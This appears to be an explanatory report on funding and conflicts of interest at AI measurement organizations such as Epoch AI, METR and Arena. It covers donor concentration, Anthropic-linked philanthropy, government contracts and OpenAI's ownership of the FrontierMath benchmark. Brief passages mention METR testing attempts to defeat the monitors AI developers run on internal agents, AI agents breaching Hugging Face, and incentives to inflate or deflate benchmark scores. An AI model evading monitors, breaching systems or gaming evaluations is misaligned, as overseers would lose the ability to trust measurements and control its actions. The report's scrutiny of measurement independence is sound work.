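# Funding and conflicts of interest among organizations that measure AI

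## AI measurement organizations and what a conflict of interest is

AI measurement organizations are groups outside AI developers that publish data or test results about AI. They count the specialized chips that run AI, locate the data centers that house them, estimate how much computing was used to train models, and test what those models can do. Governments, investors and journalists rely on their figures because private firms hold most of the underlying information. Foundations, governments, AI companies, chip firms and investors fund the work, and some of these funders stand to gain or lose from the results.

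Conflicts of interest matter more if AI measurements have legal consequences. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, and any such agreement needs someone to check whether the parties comply. An institution that does this, called a verification body, could use measurements that outside organizations already make, but whether it should depends partly on who paid for them.

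### Four kinds of organization

Trackers keep running public records of AI models, chips, data centers or training runs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that grew out of a volunteer group formed in 2021, maintains databases of AI hardware, data centers, investment and training compute, which is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Epoch AI also makes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of hard mathematics problems. The two roles are open to different errors, because chip counts rely on documents and inference, while the reliability of a benchmark score depends heavily on who has seen the questions.

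Evaluators test particular models or check a developer's safety claims, often with access that the public lacks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete on its own. It has also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, and has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents. Evaluators can do these last two kinds of work only if the company gives them access.

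Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, runs a leaderboard, a public ranking of models based on users' votes. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The organization, then called LMArena, reported that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes the test hard to memorize. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer if it reads well. Arena has no fixed set of tasks, but this report groups it with benchmark makers because it does the same job.

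Industry analysts sell estimates and forecasts about chips, data centers or AI companies. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 chip vendors and more than 60 buyers, with forecasts to 2030. Its analysts count each type of chip in two ways. They use factory orders for silicon wafers, packaging and memory to calculate how many chips could exist, and they track actual shipments. They then reconcile the two counts and estimate how many chips each large buyer has installed.

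AI developers also test their own models. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting conflicts of interest among the main problems in deciding who should write the tests. Giving the work to outsiders removes the most obvious conflict, but any conflicts from the outsiders' own ties still have to be addressed.

### Why a verification body might want their data

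Many of the proposed agreements depend on a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. States would declare their chips on joining, and inspectors would monitor the declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and judged that monitoring declared chips and tracking newly made ones are both tractable. Finding undeclared chips is harder, especially as the threshold falls, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

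A verification body may also have few inspectors, or none that a suspected state will admit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state from methods that need its approval. Inspections need approval, but a public chip count or a list of data centers compiled from permits and satellite images does not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a comparable role for whistleblowers, who can supply information that foreign inspectors have no other way to get.

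Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to test how much public data can contribute. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known firms and some unknown. It had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones.

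Suppose China joined an agreement and declared 700,000 chips. A verification body could compare the declaration with the estimate of 1.12 million and ask about the other 420,000. The gap would be a reason to request an inspection, but it would not establish a violation, because the estimate might be wrong or the two counts might cover different chip types. China might well respond first by asking who had paid for the estimate.

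No verification body for AI exists as of early December 2026. The closest candidates are forums for cooperation. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The law professor Magliveras (2026) lists its functions, which include building capacity, aligning technical standards and sharing best practice, but not inspection. The organization may accept money from corporations if its council approves and the money does not distort its purposes, so such a body could have its own conflicts of interest.

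In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official wording, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commits them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but does not mention verification. The same month, twenty nations, not including the United States, called for a global oversight body. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) noted that the call echoed a proposal from Anthropic, one of the companies such a body would presumably oversee.

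No international AI inspectorate appears imminent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), concludes that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research, testing and talks with public authorities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risk. It predicts that a layered arrangement, possibly including technical channels between expert bodies, will emerge over at least a year or two, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Existing measurement organizations could plausibly supply evidence to such an arrangement well before it has inspectors.

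### Conflict, bias and error

A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that a reasonable outsider would expect to sway a measurement, whether or not it did. Bias is a systematic lean in the results. Error is any gap between a result and the truth, and it has two parts:

measurement = true value + bias + random error

Repeating a measurement many times averages out the random error but leaves the bias. A conflict of interest is a fact about the people who measure and the people who pay them, not a component of the measurement error. An investigator finds it by reading contracts, accounts and employment histories, whereas finding bias requires a comparison with a better measurement, which may not exist.

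A measurement can mislead even when no one has a conflict of interest. Anyone who read Epoch AI's list of data centers as a count of the world's AI chips would get a number more than six times too low, because its researchers looked for large sites. A conflict of interest also doesn't always distort the results, since an evaluator that takes a company's money may still report exactly what it found.

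Published scores can also be biased when every individual measurement is honest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates developers, testers, customers and funders. To mimic how scores reach the public, a model's published score in the simulation is always the highest of its noisy scores so far. If a model's scores scatter around their true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent runs will be about 3 points too high on average. Someone with an interest in a high score can therefore inflate it without faking a run, by choosing which result to publish, and most measurements involve choices of this kind.

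Developers' published scores do seem to favor their own models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, cites work showing that third-party tests often give substantially lower scores than developers report. Some of the difference arises because developers frequently word the test instructions in nonstandard ways, which may or may not be self-serving. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that the scores are biased than it is of the developers' motives.

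This is why the definition does not require proof of influence. RAND's research policy is to avoid "both the appearance and reality" of conflicts. Appearance may matter even more in verification, where measurers have to persuade a government that would rather reject their finding and cannot see how they made their choices.

### The kinds of conflict

Eight kinds come up with measurement organizations.

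- Payment by the measured party: an AI company or chip firm pays the organization that measures it, through a grant, a fee or a purchase.
- Ownership of the test: a company whose models will take a test owns the questions or can see the answers, as in the dispute over OpenAI's part in FrontierMath.
- In-kind support: the organization receives help other than money, such as free model use, computing time or hardware.
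- Access dependence: the organization relies on a measured company for models or information that the company may withdraw.
- Investments: the organization, its staff or its funders hold assets whose price could move with the result.
- Staff movement: the people who measure a company used to work there, or may want to.
- A funder's political aims: a donor favors a particular law or policy, and some results would help the case for it.
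- Funding by a state party: a government bound by the agreement pays for measurements that bear on its own compliance or a rival's.

One organization can easily have several conflicts of interest at once. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models and could cut off its access to the systems it examines. It also receives funding from the British government's AI Security Institute, which would become a state-party conflict only if Britain signed an agreement that METR's findings helped to enforce.

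### Which way a conflict pulls

One has to know which error would benefit the payer before deciding whether to worry about a conflict of interest or correcting for it. The same payer can benefit from different errors in different settings.

An AI developer with a product to sell can profit from a score that is too high. Laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Reiter (2025) observed that high leaderboard rankings are worth real money, especially from investors. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta submitted to Arena a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model specially tuned for conversational style, which differed substantially from the one it released to the public.

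A legal threshold can reverse a developer's incentive to seek high scores. The European Union's AI Act already requires testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Dave and colleagues note that leading developers have tied their own deployment decisions to capability thresholds. A high score on a test of cyberattack skill, for example, could then delay a model's release or bring extra obligations. A company might therefore want the same model to score high on mathematics and low on cyberattacks.

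Such an incentive can sway an estimate of training compute through a small change in one assumption. An outsider typically multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run, and utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. A hypothetical 90-day run on 30,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would total about 8.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 35% utilization and about 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 45%. Both utilization figures are defensible, and outsiders usually cannot observe the true one. If an agreement set its limit at 10<sup>26</sup>, the choice between them would decide whether the run appeared to violate it. A developer would then have reason to argue for 35%, even if it welcomed the higher estimate when trying to impress investors with its scale.

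Chip sellers' incentives can change in a similar way. High estimates of future demand support their share prices and encourage suppliers to expand. But some proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would cap chip production or restrict exports. Under those rules, a seller would gain from a low count of the chips it had already shipped.

States would have the strongest motives. A government gains when someone finds its rival in violation, so it has reason to prefer a high estimate of the rival's chips and equal reason to prefer a low estimate of its own. An organization that counted chips in both countries on a grant from one of them would be under pressure to overestimate the rival's chips and underestimate the funder's.

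The best-known distortions of model scores so far, such as Meta's, have raised them, because companies have mostly used scores to sell models. These cases are a poor guide to how companies would behave under an agreement, when they might want their models to look weak. An organization that has become good at catching inflated results may still have little practice with that problem.

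## Tracing grants from foundations and governments

An investigator looking for conflicts of interest can start with donations, because many nonprofits disclose who gives them money and how much. Epoch AI, for example, publishes an itemized list.

### Adding up Epoch AI's donations

Epoch AI, in *Funders*, itemizes donations of $70,000 or more, the earliest from June 2022. Adding up the stated amounts by donor gives these totals:

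| Donor | Stated donations | Share of stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | not stated | – |

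The total is $50,056,707, and nearly all of it comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A concentration index puts this in one number. Economists use the same index, under the name Herfindahl–Hirschman, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. One squares each donor's share and adds the squares:

H = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

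The concentration index would be 1 if a single donor gave everything and 0.1 if ten donors gave equal amounts. For Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving's share contributes 0.9136 and the other seven donors with stated amounts add 0.0004, so the index is about 0.914. This is equivalent to about 1.09 equal donors.

Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly half of everything it has given the organization. Its share would still be 93% without that month's donations, so one very large grant does not explain the result.

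Coefficient Giving designated about $3.4 million of its funding for Epoch AI for specific purposes: $2.74 million for a public data center tracker, $600,000 for computing, and $70,000 to improve the FrontierMath benchmark. The other 93% was general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it sees fit. A general grant gives the funder less say over any single estimate than a client has over work it ordered. The funder's leverage comes when the grant is up for renewal, because that decision affects the whole organization.

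Epoch AI may not need to seek renewal for some time. Epoch AI (2026) reported spending $5 million in 2025, so the October grant would last about four and a half years at that rate. The money would run out sooner if spending kept growing, as it did by 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI gives no term for the grant. Still, a large reserve gives the researchers some protection, since they could publish several unwelcome findings before they had to ask for more money.

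Donors can also influence the evidence by choosing what to pay for. Epoch AI wrote in January 2026 that larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking of data centers to China and other countries. If a donor pays for thorough coverage of one country and nobody pays for the same coverage of its rival, the published record will be lopsided even if every entry is right. A verification body would need to know which countries a tracker had the money to search before concluding from a short list of sites that a country has few data centers.

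Coefficient Giving has its own reason to want accurate numbers, since a funder that plans its spending around an estimate is worse off if the estimate is wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages its AI governance and policy work, told Epoch AI that Epoch AI's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" in Coefficient Giving's forecasts of AI timelines. Epoch AI chose to publish that testimonial, so it is not neutral evidence of the reports' quality.

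### Payments without amounts

Epoch AI also names organizations that have paid for its work or collaborated on it, but gives no amounts. The list includes four AI developers. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark and, in 2026, a data audit and a verifier for a related set of open problems. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned evaluations of their models, and Anthropic took part in a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Among the investors listed, Bridgewater's AIA Labs bought consultations, and Sequoia Capital Global Equities bought research on how reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, was scaling. Epoch AI says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

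Coefficient Giving's share would fall below half only if the missing amounts exceeded $45.6 million, about nine times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. That is implausible, so the finding that one funder dominates is safe. The order of the smaller payers is much less certain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the second-largest donor, with $646,000 over two grants, and a single contract above that sum would put an AI company in second place.

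Epoch AI's annual totals allow a rough estimate of the funding missing from its itemized donations. It reported raising $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, which implies about $7.4 million for 2024. Its itemized donations come to about $10.0 million for 2025 but only $4.2 million for 2024, so about $3.5 million over the two years came from somewhere else. Client fees are the most likely source, along with small donations and the Schmidt Sciences grant. By this estimate, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money Epoch AI raised in those two years, compared with 90% of its itemized donations.

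These figures are approximate, and the gap for 2025 alone, about $345,000, looks oddly small. Epoch AI lists twelve engagements dated wholly or partly to that year, and says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. The gap would average less than $30,000 per engagement, small enough that Epoch AI could have left them off the list. More likely, it counted some of the fees in 2024, or recorded grants and fees on different dates. A published total for client income would settle the question without revealing what any one client paid.

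A small share of income can also matter a good deal to a particular result, since a fee worth 5% of an organization's budget might pay for an entire benchmark. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships. The proposal is for auditors with deep access to a company's private information. Epoch AI is mostly not that kind of auditor, but the reasoning also applies to a tracker that sells work to the companies it tracks. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, is among the paper's many contributors.

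Epoch AI's choice of clients makes conflicts of interest more likely. It prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, because it wants its research to inform those decisions. That aim is sensible, but the people who make such decisions tend to run the companies and governments that Epoch AI measures. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from their executives.

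Epoch AI responds to this concern mainly by claiming editorial independence. Before it accepts a project, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It does not lobby or recommend policies. These commitments are useful, but Epoch has an interest in how its practices are seen, and outsiders cannot test them without seeing the contracts. The commitment to editorial independence also covers only "publishable" outputs, so a client could leave a report's wording entirely to the researchers and still have the right to keep the report private.

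### Epoch AI's shares

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in the industry it tracks, holding semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most." In other words, if AI grows faster than investors expect, there will be more to measure, measuring it will probably cost more, and the shares will have risen to help pay for it. Investors would call this a hedge, and it makes some sense as a way to manage a charity's reserves.

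Epoch AI's approach is harder to defend as a way of managing a conflict of interest. It names no companies and does not say how much it has invested. An organization that owns chip shares and publishes figures on chips has the same reason as chip sellers to prefer high estimates of demand. The effect on any single estimate is probably slight, because one publication is unlikely to move the price of a very large company by much and the staff do not own the portfolio. A government trying to discredit a chip count would still bring up the shares.

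AI developers have begun to set a stricter rule for evaluators with internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements and says that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating." Epoch AI mostly tests models from outside, so the rule does not apply to it, but a verification body would have little reason to ask less of a tracker. The problem of equity holdings grew a little in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, because any portfolio of AI stocks might now contain them.

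### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

A donor list that names Coefficient Giving does not show whose money it was. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, its staff recommend grants to a wide range of donors, and several bodies then pay the grants. These bodies include a public charity, a social welfare organization, the Good Ventures Foundation, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts. To find the original source of Epoch AI's $47.8 million, an investigator would need to know which of these bodies paid each grant.

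Most of this money probably came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the money that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple also have formal power over Coefficient Giving, since both sit on the boards of the two entities that employ most of its staff, and Tuna chairs both boards.

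Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which named him as a participant in its $124 million Series A funding round of May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report from the day of the company's stock market debut. According to the Times, Moskovitz was also a nonvoting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

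Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the transferred stake at $500 million and described the recipient as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns. The stake would be worth billions of dollars now, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $60 billion at the start of 2025 to $1.5 trillion at its debut.

The transfer largely removes the couple's personal financial motive, but the nonprofit can presumably still give more if Anthropic's shares rise. As long as the nonprofit is anonymous, no one can check whether any of that money would reach Coefficient Giving or Epoch AI. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Coefficient Giving's July 2026 statement that much of its expected future funding depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets," and interprets this as AI wealth. That seems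 likely, although Coefficient Giving did not say so.

Two of Epoch AI's other donors also have ties to the Anthropic funding round announced in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round and gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took part in it, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy he founded with his wife, Wendy, paid for a FrontierMath pilot in December 2025. The 2021 announcement does not show what stake, if any, either man holds today. But Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together account for 97% of Epoch AI's itemized donations, so almost all of that money came from or through people who helped finance Anthropic at the start.

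Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). He is married to Anthropic's president and was once a roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He has worked on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Coefficient Giving does not list him on either board, so he appears to have no formal say in its grants. He does have a long working relationship with people who do, which nobody has a good way to quantify.

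### The coming wave of Anthropic money

Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could soon far exceed all of these sums. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that 80% at $112 billion at the offering price, about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. If 1% of it went to measurement organizations, they would receive $1.1 billion, more than twenty times all of Epoch AI's itemized donations to date.

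The money will arrive over time, and some of it may never arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and AI share prices are volatile. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledge at about $38 billion. Its value tripled over the next eight months and could fall just as fast. Pollard described Coefficient Giving as the organization best placed to direct the new donations.

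The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026 recommends outside review of developers' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits likely to do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could satisfy the rule while depending on donations from people who own many.

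Moskovitz's political aims and the nonprofit's Anthropic holdings both give these donors a reason to prefer general estimates of AI progress that err on the high side. Moskovitz has said publicly that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Evidence of rapid progress helps to make that case, and it might also raise Anthropic's share price. The two interests could conflict if one of Anthropic's own training runs came near a legal limit on compute, because a campaigner for a slowdown might want the limit enforced and the shareholders would not.

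For these ties to put explicit pressure on an Epoch AI researcher, someone at Coefficient Giving would have to dislike a result, connect it to an interest of the donors, and let Epoch AI know that the next grant depended on it. None of the ties is evidence that this has happened. A more realistic worry is that a researcher might anticipate a donor's wishes without being told, which would be much harder to detect.

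### The funder's policy and its reply

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to list relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and to update the list at least once a year. The relationships include family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be disclosure to the people approving the grant, an independent reviewer, or recusal. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and Coefficient Giving generally discourages them from joining the boards of organizations it funds.

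Open Philanthropy published an earlier summary in 2025 with slightly firmer wording. In that version, the legal team drew up a list of material conflicts that required staff to take particular steps, whereas in the current one the team "recommends mitigation measures." The current summary also adds the section on nonprofit boards. Both documents are summaries, so the full rules may not have changed.

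The bigger limitation is that the policy covers only conflicts between "an individual's private interests" and that person's duties to Coefficient Giving. This might well include a grant officer who owned Anthropic shares or was married to an Anthropic executive. But it leaves out an unnamed nonprofit that holds billions of dollars in Anthropic stock and may finance future grants, because the nonprofit is not an individual. The summary also doesn't explain whether Moskovitz and Tuna, as board members, must recuse themselves from grants that bear on Anthropic. The policy is reasonable for a foundation's staff, but it doesn't cover most of the ties described above.

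When Smith told Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that some people saw his organization as the "Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. This is a fair answer to a question about that rivalry, but Berger did not discuss how Anthropic's share price might affect his budget.

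In a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders," Coefficient Giving conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. An article in Transformer reported the admission approvingly and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder, so some of the journalists who cover the subject also depend on its money. The same article quoted Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accusing Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation alone is weak evidence, because Elmore's organization wanted the money and a foundation may refuse a grant for many reasons.

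### Who pays for evaluations across the field

Epoch AI is only one organization, and its donors might not be typical. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it. The study mapped 519 evaluations, tracing each cited test to the organization that performed it and to that organization's funders.

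Of these evaluations, 68% were classed as internal, meaning that the developer did the work itself. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside organizations appeared in the system cards of several developers, and some developers funded organizations that helped to evaluate them. The rest of the money came mainly from the same small group of foundations, companies and governments.

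Some repetition would occur even if funders and evaluators were paired at random, because there are few of either. The researchers therefore compared the concentration they observed with what chance would produce, and found it significantly greater. This rules out chance, but the concentration could still have an innocent explanation. Few donors have both the money and the interest to pay for testing AI models, and those who do may all favor the handful of organizations with the necessary skills.

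The study also counts evaluations rather than dollars, so a quick test counts as much as a project that took months. It can include only the funding that organizations disclose, so company funding is probably more extensive than the map shows. An evaluator that hides a company's payment would look more independent in the map than one that reports it.

A shared funder matters most when two organizations appear to confirm each other's findings. After a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside groups to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If Epoch AI and Redwood Research reached the same conclusion about a model, their findings would be separate work by different people, but not fully independent, because the two organizations share a main donor.

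Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes this criticism much more forcefully against the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organizations whose open letter called for AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires, their charitable foundations and a steady exchange of staff tie the members to the AI industry. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, contends that the forum's written standard for independence lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

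Bak-Coleman's evidence concerns ties, and the sequel's main illustration is a comic story about an invented company, so the posts do not establish that anyone slanted a result. But the point about donors' shareholdings is a good one. In Moskovitz's case, for example, the public knows about the stake from news reports and a spokesman's statement, and still does not know who holds it.

### Government money

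Governments also pay Epoch AI, which doesn't publish those amounts either. Epoch AI lists consultations for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024–25, a short 2025 study of chip generations for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British research funder), and technical consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026. Its review of 2025 differs slightly from this list, naming the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office among that year's clients. The institute is part of the department, so both names may refer to the same work. The AI Office's 2025 consultation may have been too small to list.

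An investigator can fill some of these gaps with records that the payer publishes. The European Union publishes notices of its larger contracts in a database called Tenders Electronic Daily, and Britain runs similar services. A consultation worth a few tens of thousands of euros may fall below the publication threshold, in which case the investigator would have to ask for the details.

The form of a payment matters at least as much as its size. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish between AI evaluations developed by a government alone, by a government working with a contractor, by a third party with a government grant, and by an AI company. A contract typically specifies what the contractor must deliver, and may give the government ownership of the result or a veto over publication. A grant usually lets the researchers choose their method and decide whether to publish, although the government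 still decides whether to renew the grant.

Secrecy is the most visible condition attached to Epoch AI's government work. The organization prefers projects it can publish but makes exceptions, giving the example of consulting for governments on sensitive topics. A government may have good reasons for secrecy, since an assessment of a rival's computing power could reveal how the government gathers intelligence. But neither a verification body nor the other parties to an agreement could then tell whether an unpublished estimate for one government differed from Epoch AI's public figure.

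Politics can also change what a government wants measured. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on crime and national security. Four months later, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An outside group that relied on either body for contracts would have had a strong incentive to adjust its research to the new priorities. If a government joined an AI agreement, any group it funded would also have a conflict of interest, because its funder would be a party to the agreement.

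Berger told Smith that government institutes have also had a hard time keeping staff, and argued that philanthropists should pay for expertise until governments are ready to regulate. Anyone who runs a large philanthropy has an interest in that argument, but it is plausible. If governments later hire people whom the foundations trained, as Berger expects, those people could bring some of the conflicts described above into public service.

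Opponents of AI regulation already make a version of this complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns Jason Matheny, who founded a technology policy center at Georgetown University before holding senior posts in the Biden White House. According to the newspaper, Matheny used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Both Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. These ties do not make the policies wrong, and Anthropic may have supported them for the same reasons as other supporters. But a government accused of breaking an AI agreement could make the same argument about a public agency's measurement, so an investigator should check where the agency's experts previously worked and who paid them.

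## Reading the contract behind a commissioned benchmark: FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and has used its scores on the benchmark to promote new models. OpenAI also owns the original 300 problems and can see most of the answers. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support six weeks after launching the benchmark and explained the ownership and access about a month later, after people complained. Because Epoch AI then described the terms one by one, outsiders know more about this contract than about most deals between an AI developer and a measurement organization.

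### The launch and the o3 score

The investor Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached a deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI ordered 300 problems.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on November 8, 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is an exact number or another object that a program can check, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. Epoch AI tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The announcement did not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI later added the acknowledgment and conflict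 of interest statement that now appear beneath it.

On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, which it compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI revised its paper to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from that phrase that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, owned the problems, and had many of the solutions when it set the record.

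### The complaint and the first replies

On January 18, 2025, an Epoch AI contractor objected in a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret. According to the post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in reply. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that he said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. He said OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions" but had agreed verbally not to train on them. He added that Epoch AI had a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, which would allow independent checks.

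The part about the holdout set was too favorable. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set and could not vouch for OpenAI's score before using it. In a fuller clarification, Epoch AI then said that OpenAI would receive the holdout problems after all, but not their solutions. When OpenAI published its 25.2% score, nobody outside the company could check it.

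### What each term of the contract allowed

The public knows the contract through Epoch AI's summaries, so the full text may contain limits that the summaries omit.

OpenAI owns all 300 problems, including those in the holdout set. As Epoch AI notes, this is typical of commissioned work. Epoch AI, whose name is on the benchmark, therefore cannot decide alone to publish an old problem, sell access to Google or give the set to another tester, though OpenAI's ownership does not change a model's score.

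OpenAI also receives the problem statements and all the solutions except those to the holdout problems. It can test its own models as often as it likes, at any stage of development and with any amount of computing power, and choose which score to announce. Every other developer has to wait for Epoch AI to run the test. The summaries contain no mention of a written restriction on how OpenAI may use the problems internally.

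The holdout set was to contain 50 problems. Epoch AI chose them at random, according to the conflict of interest statement that Besiroglu and colleagues added to their announcement. A hand-picked set could be easier or harder than the rest, which would spoil any comparison. Withholding the solutions keeps a model from memorizing them, but a developer with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or have a stronger model try. This protection has weakened as models have improved, since they can now produce many of the missing solutions.

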